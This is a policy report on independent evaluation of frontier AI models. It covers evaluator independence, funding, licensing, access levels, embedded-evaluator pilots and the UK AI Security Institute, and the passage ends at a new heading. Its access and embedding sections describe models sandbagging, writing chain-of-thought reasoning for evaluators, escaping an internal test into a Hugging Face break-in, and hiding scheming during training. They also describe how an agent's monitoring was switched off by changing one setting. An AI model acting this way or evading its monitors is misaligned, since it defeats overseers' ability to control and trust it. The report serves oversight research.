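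The Anthropic example also counts slightly in METR's favour, because Bak-Coleman's evidence for it is METR's own list of disclosures, which included something the checklist did not require. But a standard should not have to rely on evaluators disclosing more than it requires.

Bak-Coleman's evidence about competitors is weaker. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, an AI research company, as an outside assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, but Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over it. The usual remedy would be to disclose such ties, so that readers could judge whether Goodfire had a reason to be hard on OpenAI.

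The desire for future access is a harder problem. Every evaluator that wants to keep testing a company's models has a motive to stay on good terms with the company, and disclosing this motive does not solve the problem because everyone already knows about it. Donors' financial stakes are easier to disclose but hard to avoid, because many of the people willing to pay for AI safety work made their money in technology.

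According to Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators and company staff often belong to the same professional networks and hold similar views about which AI risks matter. They may therefore overlook the same problems, even when they have no financial ties. An evaluation team could reduce this risk by including people from outside the AI field, such as hospital staff or network engineers.

The Code requires "suitable" conflict of interest policies but doesn't define "suitable", so AEF-1 could easily become the document that evaluators cite. If the AI Office accepts AEF-1, it should probably add questions about the previous few years, pending job offers and major donors. Evaluators would have to disclose more, but the added questions would not exclude anyone from a small field.

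### Separating payment from evaluation

A disclosure rule reveals an evaluator's dependence on a company but does not reduce it. Several proposals would reduce that dependence by changing how money reaches the evaluator.

| Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The provider | The evaluator has a reason to please its client |
| The regulator | The provider | The regulator needs the power to impose its choice |
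| A fund's administrator | Providers, through the fund | Companies may influence the fund |
| The evaluator itself | Donors | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have stakes in AI |
| The regulator | Taxpayers | Public budgets are small |

The most developed idea is a common fund that frontier AI companies pay into. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, calls it the AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. The plan presents the fund as more stable than philanthropy, which has paid for much of the work so far.

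At present, a provider that needs a cyber evaluation picks the evaluator, pays it, and decides the next year whether to hire it again. With a fund, the provider would pay its contribution whatever the result, and an administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. The provider could no longer drop an evaluator for reporting a serious problem, but the administrator could. The administrator's independence would therefore matter, and an industry body whose members build the models is not an obvious choice to run the fund in the long term.

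Kalkar and colleagues also favour a fund to make evaluators financially independent without burdening taxpayers. They would set aside a protected reserve for disputes. If a company contested a finding, the fund's administrator could pick a second evaluator who had no part in the original work and would be paid from the reserve. The idea comes from Britain's financial regulator, which can require an independent expert to review a firm's activities at the firm's expense. Some of them work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though their argument does not depend on it.

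The British model might suit the EU better than a fund. The AI Office would choose an evaluator or approve a shortlist, and the provider would pay, so the Office would not need to collect or distribute money. Under the current Act, the Office can appoint an expert for its own evaluation, but a provider can still choose who carries out the external evaluation that the Code requires. The Office could suggest a shortlist now, but it would probably need new legislation to impose one.

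Neither arrangement fully removes the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access. A fund can guarantee that a critical evaluator gets paid, but the company could still refuse to give that evaluator access to its next AI model. To prevent this, whoever assigns the evaluators would also need the power to make companies accept them.

### Licensing evaluators in the United States

Several American states have started with the evaluators' credentials. In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An organisation applies to the state's Government Operations Agency and must demonstrate its expertise, its independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. Kalkar and colleagues compared this law with others. Four of them show how different the approaches are:

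| Law | Status | Must developers have an evaluation? | Who approves the evaluators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, which can select up to five for a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | No approving body named |
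| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |

California will license evaluators but does not require anyone to use them. Illinois requires audits but has no licensing body, and its only requirements for auditors are that they be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The EU is closer to Illinois, because signatories to the Code must bring in outside evaluators, but no public body approves them.

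A licence mainly helps people who cannot judge an evaluator themselves. An insurer or a hospital could look for one before trusting a report. The AI Office would also not have to examine the same evaluator again with each Model Report. But a licence could remain valid after the evaluator's skills are out of date. An evaluator that was good at testing chatbots in 2024 might be poor at testing AI agents in 2026. A bill in Ohio would allow the state to revoke a licence if the holder uses obsolete methods or loses its independence.

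The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed licensing system could do more to protect AI companies than people. This could happen under Connecticut's law, where a company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case and so would have a reason to look for the most lenient approved evaluator. Under the Code, by contrast, an external evaluation informs the AI Office but does not give the provider a legal defence.

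### Lessons from audits of online platforms

The EU already has some experience of reviews that companies pay for. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform hires the auditor, much as an AI provider hires an evaluator.

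Article 37 of the DSA is far more specific than the Code about business ties. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to sell it any in the 12 months after. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform must give it access to all relevant data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will respond to the recommendations or explain why it will not follow them.

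These rules deal with auditors' financial ties much better than with the difficulty of the work. When platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, many of the audits had been done by large accountancy and consulting firms. Such firms can check whether a platform explains its decisions to users, but it is much harder to judge whether the platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against a systemic risk, as the DSA also requires, because there is no agreed way to measure that. An AI evaluator faces the same problem when a company asks whether its model is safe enough.

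The audits have also not replaced the Commission's own investigations. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. One case does not show that the audits are useless, and they may well have led platforms to document their procedures better. But the Commission needed its own investigators to reach the decision to fine X, and it is likely to need its own testers for AI models too.

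The DSA also sets a precedent for making companies pay for their supervision. The Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee for this, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income. The AI Act contains no such fee. If legislators added one, they would have to make sure the calculation method was set out in the right type of legal act. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had not done so.

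The DSA's simplest lesson for AI concerns time. EU rules and the evaluators' own standard differ widely in how much of a person's or organisation's past they take into account:

| Who is under review | Period covered |
|---|---|
| Members of the Scientific Panel | Jobs, consulting and research funding over the previous five years |
| Experts the Commission appoints for an evaluation | Contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months |
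| DSA auditors | Related services for 12 months before and after the audit |
| Evaluators using AEF-1 | Employment at the time of the evaluation |
| Provider-engaged evaluators under the Code | No set period |

Evaluators hired by providers have the closest commercial relationship with the companies they assess, apart from the DSA's auditors, yet the Code sets no period during which they must have been free of other business ties to the provider. The AI Office could probably fill this gap through its scoring system by giving a low independence score to any evaluator that had sold the provider other services within 12 months of the evaluation, and by asking it to disclose older ties going back several years.

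## How much access do outside evaluators need, and should they work inside the companies?

A well-qualified, independent evaluator can still miss a dangerous capability if the provider gives it too little access or time. The Code of Practice tells signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but hardly explains what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that "appropriate" can refer to best practice among providers, to the state of the art, or to something more innovative than either. One provider could let evaluators only exchange text with its model, another could give them access to its model's internals, and both could say they had followed the Code.

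Their paper appeared in January 2026, when outside evaluators did almost all their testing remotely. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator, and how much time the evaluator has.

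Access to the model ranges from none before release to full white-box access. The paper draws the boundaries a little differently than some other authors do. It counts chains of thought and helpful-only versions as black-box access, because the evaluator still reads only text. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on its own data. White-box access adds the model's activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator decide exactly what further training should reward.

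The information can concern the training data, the model's set-up (such as its standing instructions and tools), the company's own test results, or its safeguards, and a company can disclose each in more or less detail. For its own tests, a company might at minimum state that its results do not contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

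Evaluators often get much less time than the Code's 20 business days. In 2025, they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of those days. Evaluators with less than about three weeks mostly reuse old tests, and often cannot repeat a test that goes wrong.

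More of one aspect of access does not make up for too little of another. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, is very hard to find through black-box testing, even with a full description of the training data. A thousand pages of documents are not much use to an evaluator who has only a few days to finish.

### Three access levels

The paper combines these aspects into three access levels, AL1 to AL3:

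| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What it may miss | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text input and output, chains of thought, a helpful-only version, basic information | Obvious capabilities and weaknesses | Capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning; backdoors | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the responses of safety filters, and details of the company's test methods | Hidden capabilities, more precise scores, weak safeguards | Deliberate underperformance that shows only in the model's internals | Large jumps in capability |
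| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training methods and full internal reports | Much of what the other levels miss | Risks that depend on how the company uses the model internally | Exceptional jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's. They also warn that following best practice does not necessarily satisfy the Code.

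The levels are less clear on time. AL1 and AL2 both come with at least 20 business days, yet the paper describes AL1 evaluators as too rushed to design new tests. An AL1 evaluator with 20 days could probably design some. The three days with GPT-6 Astra fell short of even the lowest level, though OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer.

According to the paper, AL2 is achievable because companies have already provided most of its parts at some point. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given the British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters and details of how they work and where they are weak. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, so most of the evidence for its value comes from models whose parameters anyone can download.

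### One test at two levels

The following example uses invented numbers. An evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help a novice who is having trouble growing a dangerous virus. The evaluator has a private test of 200 multiple-choice questions, on which expert virologists average 45 percent. The provider has said it will add stronger safeguards if the model reaches that score.

At AL1, the evaluator uses the helpful-only version, so refusals are not a problem. The model scores 34 percent, or 37 percent with the best prompt the evaluator can find. The evaluator reports that the model is below expert level.

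At AL2, the evaluator can first measure the score more precisely. If a model gets a question right 40 percent of the time and the evaluator asks it ten times, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 10), or about 15 percentage points, so the result could easily be 30 or 50 percent. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the 40 percent directly from a single query. This works only when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, its answer depends on the reasoning it happens to produce, so the evaluator still has to ask repeatedly.

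The evaluator then fine-tunes the model on 1,000 ordinary virology questions, none of them from the test, and the score rises to 58 percent. The fine-tuning either taught the model something new or brought out knowledge it already had. To find out which, the evaluator gives an older model the same training, and its score rises by only 4 points. Most of the newer model's gain therefore probably came from knowledge it already had, although a more capable model may also learn more from the same material.

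The AL1 result was a false negative. Asking more questions at AL1 would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. The difference matters most if outsiders could fine-tune the model, because its parameters have leaked or because the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

Even an evaluator with AL2 access could miss sandbagging, where a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Reading the chain of thought is of limited help. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes wrote its reasoning for an audience, once including the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. The difficulty of detecting sandbagging is the best argument for AL3, which lets the evaluator look for signs of it in the model's activations. Apollo Research argues that without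 deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control, which could undermine the Code.

### What deeper access costs

The most serious risk of giving outside evaluators access is to the model's parameters, also called its weights. Remote access usually depends on passwords or digital keys, and someone who steals these from an evaluator could copy the weights or remove safeguards. Even log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

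Companies also worry about trade secrets. An evaluator who works for several developers may learn how one of them trains its models and, without meaning to, use that knowledge when advising another.

Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Employees have to set up the connection, answer questions and watch for misuse, often just before a release, when they are busiest. A 20-day evaluation can delay the release, or the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the evaluator tests a different version from the one customers get.

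Evaluators also need to keep their private tests secret, and a provider that logs what passes through its servers can read the questions. The provider will want to monitor an evaluator more closely when it has deeper access, and is then likely to see more of the test. The Commission can order a provider to stop logging during a formal evaluation, but an evaluator engaged by the provider can rely only on its contract.

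### Technical and legal remedies

The simplest technical remedy is structured access. The company keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and the evaluator sends instructions through an interface that allows some white-box analysis. For example, the evaluator could submit a small program that looks for signs of deception in the model's activations and get back only a score.

Secure enclaves could protect both the company's model and the evaluator's test. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot normally read. The company would put in the model, the evaluator would put in the test, and only the result would come out. A company could also prove that a particular model produced a reported score by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues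 think these tools need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at this scale, and current enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

More familiar legal remedies include non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which limit what evaluators can reveal, and written rules of engagement, which set out what they may test. A company can also record every file an evaluator opens and issue accounts that expire automatically. In return, it can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed limits. Giving the evaluator a locked room and a company laptop can also avoid many of the risks of remote access.

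### Why evaluators might need to be inside

The main argument for embedded evaluation is that it gives evaluators better information, though security is another. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a white paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that some risks depend on how a company runs its models as well as on the models themselves. Developers now use their best models to write code and do research long before releasing them to customers. An evaluator with AL3 access to the finished model would still not know whether the company noticed when an internal agent misbehaved.

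The break-in at Hugging Face happened when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have prevented it, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Training can also hide evidence. Halfway through training, a model may show signs of scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) and then stop showing them, even though the tendency remains. When OpenAI trained its o3 model, the rate at which its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 percent to more than 20 percent. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks it practised on, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

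### The first pilots

METR carried out the first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The evaluator could remove the label by changing one setting, and the agent was then no longer monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that a bug had left some agents unmonitored and that simple tricks could fool the monitors.

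In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They planned to stay two days and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to analyse, far too many to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The AI analysis alone cost about $400,000. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure.

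The third pilot is much larger. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) announced that six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them or their successors.

| Pilot | Evaluators | Time on site | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 1 | 3 weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
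| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | A small team | 6 days | The Hugging Face incident |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months planned | Subversion during training, testing and internal use |

If all six people work full-time, Apollo's pilot will take about 500 working days in total, compared with 15 for METR's at Anthropic. The METR pilot is still the strongest evidence for embedding, because METR found specific flaws that a remote evaluator would probably have missed. It is weaker evidence of whether a company would be as welcoming to evaluators who stayed for years or wanted to examine its next training run.

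### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

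These promises are voluntary, so a company can interpret them narrowly or drop them. Days before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving the UK AI Security Institute access beforehand, as Martino Lena notes. Both decisions may have been made in good faith, but the company alone chose how much outsiders could see.

### Three designs for embedded evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum responded to the promises with an open letter of minimum conditions, which more than 100 people signed. The Forum asks that evaluators be independent of the companies and have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. It wants each company to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. The Forum also wants protection for evaluators against retaliation, such as lawsuits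 or a loss of funding after an unflattering report. Some signatories work for organisations that could place evaluators inside the companies, so they have an interest in generous terms, though most of the conditions would also benefit the public.

GovAI's white paper recommends that evaluators start with three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. The evaluators would stay continuously, because a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits to give lasting assurance. They would take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to go to a government body eventually, if everyone else has failed to act.

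Apollo would organise the work around the company's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state why it believes its model is safe and that the evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim. For scheming, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

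- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would notice if it tried.

Specific claims make an evaluation easier to plan, and readers can see which ones the evaluators disproved. But some are very hard to verify. A single example would disprove the claim that a company's internal agents have never attempted subversion, but evaluators could hardly ever confirm it. Suppose they check 3,000 randomly chosen records of the agents at work and find no attempts. They can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent. If the agents carry out a million tasks a month, that still allows for almost 1,000 attempts a month. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators would recognise an attempt.

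A claim-based evaluation may also miss problems that no claim covers, so GovAI wants evaluators to have time to look for the unexpected. The METR evaluator at Anthropic would have found little by checking only what the company already knew. It seems best to combine a fixed list of claims that every company must support with some time each month for evaluators to investigate whatever worries them.

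### Who may publish what

Publication is the most contested part of these arrangements. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside evaluators publish. Companies have some legitimate reasons for this. A detailed report on how to fool a monitoring system could help an attacker, and a report on training methods could help a competitor.

They also have less legitimate reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment or lawsuits. A company that voluntarily hosts evaluators may be at a disadvantage, because if they record a failure, a court might later order them to hand over their notes. A company that never invited evaluators in has no such notes. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where an American court made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

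The public could be told nothing about an outside review, or be given a statement that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum would also limit the time allowed for redactions and permit them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

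Suppose evaluators find that an agent can turn off its own monitor. They could immediately report that they had found a serious flaw in the monitoring, then describe it fully once the company had fixed it. If the company hadn't fixed it after 90 days, they could say so. Readers would learn what they needed to know about the company, but not how to exploit the flaw.

GovAI mentions the option of an exit clause, which would let a company withdraw from an evaluation before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but readers would then see mostly the evaluations that went well. At the very least, the evaluators should be able to say that the company withdrew.

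Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes what Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo could therefore presumably say that OpenAI had refused it certain data, even if it could not describe the data. This right is modest but valuable, because a report that found no problems can easily reassure readers even when the evaluator saw very little.

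In the EU, a finding that never becomes public could still lead to enforcement, because the AI Office receives available reports with the Model Report and the Commission can ask the provider for more. But the Commission would have to know what to ask for, and public reports are one of the likelier places to learn that.

### Does embedding lead to capture?

Embedding evaluators in a company could encourage capture, in which people who are supposed to oversee the company begin to serve its interests, often without noticing. Evaluators who eat lunch with the company's engineers every day may come to share their assumptions, hesitate to embarrass them, or hope for a job there. They also depend on the company for their laptops, their permissions and perhaps their notes, and many of the security measures that protect trade secrets also let the company watch them work. The company can also advertise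 their presence as proof that it is safe, whatever they find.

Existing relationships add to the concern. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on testing methods for preventing scheming, and it will now assess some of the same kind of work from inside the company. That experience probably makes it one of the best-qualified organisations for the job, but Apollo may also find it harder to conclude that methods it helped to study have failed. It excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company, but that rule does not cover professional loyalty.

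Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their white paper and propose several safeguards. Evaluators could rotate between reviews, wait before taking a job at the company or its competitors, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Colleagues who work off site could check the findings. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must similarly wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

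Rotating evaluators is difficult when there are so few. If five companies each hosted two teams the size of Apollo's, they would need 60 specialists, which is more than the AI Office's whole safety unit. Replacing them regularly would take many more, and each new evaluator would spend weeks learning how the company's systems work.

Supporters of embedding can also reply that remote evaluators face these pressures too, because they want the company to invite them back and depend even more on what it chooses to tell them. An embedded evaluator can compare the official account with what staff say and what the systems do. Embedding may therefore help evaluators find many more problems but make them less willing to criticise the company. The pilots were too short to show which effect is stronger.

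GovAI points out that the American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant and that bank supervisors have a continuous presence at the largest banks. But those inspectors and supervisors work for the government and have a legal right to be there, which makes the comparison less reassuring. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes, and the evaluators know it. Rotation and cooling-off periods would not change that, but a law or a binding contract could if it prevented the company from removing evaluators because of what they found.

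### The AI Office's workshop

The AI Office is considering how embedded evaluation might work in the EU. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission invited experts to apply for an online workshop in January 2027, to which providers will also contribute. Applicants submit a proposal for how to carry out embedded evaluations. The Office will use the proposals to choose participants, then combine the proposals into a document for discussion.

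The workshop will concentrate on three subjects:

- **Qualifications.** What should embedded evaluators be able to do beyond the criteria that the Office has already discussed for other external evaluators? How can an evaluator get credit for confidential work? Should there be public grades for evaluators, and should a regulator award them?
- **Access.** Should evaluators see models that the company uses only internally, training data, monitoring systems and incident records? How long should they stay, and who settles a dispute if they want to widen their investigation?
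- **Transparency.** What may evaluators publish about their findings and about any access the company refused? On what grounds can a provider delay or redact a report, and for how long?

It may also discuss cooling-off periods, rotation, and which risks embedded evaluation suits best. Providers should have a say on security, but they have an interest in limiting what evaluators can publish, and the Office will need to weigh their views with that in mind.

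The workshop could change how much access signatories are expected to give, although it will not create legal duties. The Office wants to establish the state of the art in embedded evaluation, and the state of the art is one of the Code's standards for judging access. If the Office concluded that embedding evaluators was the best way to assess loss of control, a signatory that offered only a text connection for a few days might find it harder to call that access appropriate. The Office could gradually raise its expectations this way without new legislation.

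Embedded evaluators would spend much of their time examining how models are trained and used internally, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies before a model reaches the market. A company could accept embedded evaluators for models it sells in Europe and keep them away from a more capable model that it uses only for research.

### Hungary's proposal

Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts in an informal discussion paper published in October 2026. The team could join the work while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development, as Bede (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea again on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough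 and that governments needed to take over such initiatives.

FAST would address the main weakness of the voluntary arrangements. Its members would not depend on the company for income, and with the right law, the company could not remove them after a critical report. Unlike the evaluators in any of the other proposals, they could also act on their findings themselves.

That power would also make their job harder. Engineers may speak less openly to someone who can halt their project. If the team let a model go ahead and it then caused serious harm, the EU would share the blame, so the team might become too cautious or too reluctant to admit a mistake. The team would also have to recruit from the small group of specialists that the AI Office already struggles to hire.

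Jurisdiction is the bigger obstacle. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot simply send a team outside the EU, where most frontier developers do their research. Tanács presents the proposal as part of a push for an international agreement, which would be the simplest solution if the United States joined. Without one, the EU could pass a law requiring companies to host the team if they want to sell a model in Europe, and companies would have to decide whether the market was worth it.

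The Commission could test part of the idea under the present rules. In a formal evaluation, it can already request every level of access that a provider gives its own employees, but its experts would have to work remotely unless the company let them work on site.

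## How do national AI safety institutes get their expertise?

AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies whose own technical staff test advanced AI models. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Almost none of these institutes has legal powers like the AI Office's. They have to hire people who can build good tests, then persuade companies to let those people use their models.

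The UK AI Security Institute is the main example here because it is the best funded and the British government has published a lot about how it works.

### Hiring outside the normal rules

The Institute has more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT (2026), its parent ministry at the time. Its technical staff is more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety unit. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved the Institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

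The British civil service normally fills posts by open competition, which is slow. AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also told the Commission that it could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

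The law allows exceptions to open competition, and the Commission tried out a new kind, called a class approval, for the Institute. This lets the Institute hire a limited number of people for agreed types of role without open competition, if it gives them technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors these appointments and publishes the senior ones. It has since raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

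The exceptions are for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists research engineers, a programme manager and the chief information security officer on 24-month appointments. Short contracts suit a field that changes quickly, and they may attract people who would not join the civil service permanently. But the Institute risks losing its knowledge of a test when the people who built it leave, as the European Commission does when a contract with an outside supplier ends.

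### Pay and security clearance

Most of the AI Security Institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The Institute reaches these salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 almost doubles the base salary of £74,605. The Institute also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary into a pension, about £21,600 at that level.

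Leading AI companies pay far more, but the allowance makes the difference easier to accept. The Institute offers higher salaries to its most senior scientists, and has advertised for a chief research officer at £230,000 to £240,000. EU staff rules give the AI Office less room to offer such an allowance.

The Institute also offers staff early access to unreleased models, the chance to publish, and direct contact with the Prime Minister's office. These benefits seem to attract experienced people, as its leaders have included people who ran teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience is valuable, but hiring from the companies it tests raises the same questions about independence that private evaluators face.

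The advertised post requires a government security check and, normally, residence in Britain for the previous five years. The Institute can hire people of any nationality, but the residence rule probably excludes some good candidates from abroad. In return, cleared staff can work closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, whose staff know more about real attacks than most AI researchers.

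### Money and computing power

The Institute grew out of a UK government taskforce that began in 2023 with £100 million. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government announced another £120 million for the Institute in October 2026. The new funding alone is about fifteen times the €9 million budget of the Commission's tender for technical assistance.

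Some of that money goes to computing power. In July 2026 the Institute warned that low-budget tests can understate how dangerous a model is (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An AI agent trying to break into a network can use more computation to try more approaches and recover from mistakes. Suppose it fails every time on a budget of £20 per attempt but succeeds in one attempt out of four on £2,000. A tester who could afford only £20 per attempt would report that the model lacked the skill, while a criminal gang or a hostile government could easily pay £2,000.

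The Institute advertises "ample compute" to applicants. When the government founded it, ministers promised it priority use of Britain's public AI supercomputers, which now include Isambard-AI in Bristol. A testing body without such resources can still run compute-intensive tests if the provider lends it computing power, but then it depends on the provider for that as well as for the model.

### Access that a company can withdraw

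The Institute has agreements with the major frontier developers to test their models before release. It has no legal power to demand a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power.

Companies have cooperated partly because the testing is useful to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Some could have helped people develop biological weapons, and the developers fixed those before launch.

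The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the Institute.

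The Trump administration dropped the request 17 days after it became public. According to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American companies can now share models with the Institute again without displeasing their own government. The Institute lost little testing time, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt its main work with a request.

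A British law might not have helped much. It could require companies to hand over models they sell in Britain, but it would be hard to enforce against an American company whose government had told it not to comply. The AI Office would face a similar problem, because its powers depend largely on a model being on the EU market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

The Institute can test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without asking for access, though only after release. It tests them to measure how far the best ones are behind the most advanced closed models at hacking.

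### What the Institute publishes

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of testing. It describes rapid growth in models' abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and better safeguards. The Institute has also published an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and research on political persuasion. In that research, training models to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive but also less accurate.

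The UK institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, free software for building and running model tests, which it released in 2024. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Organisations that use the same software can exchange tests more easily and have fewer technical reasons for getting different scores. Smaller institutes also save the cost of building their own.

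The Institute's cyber team maintains a set of hacking puzzles and a growing collection of cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of computer networks for models to attack. The Institute faces the same trade-off between secrecy and outside review with these tests as the Commission does with its private ones.

### The American centre

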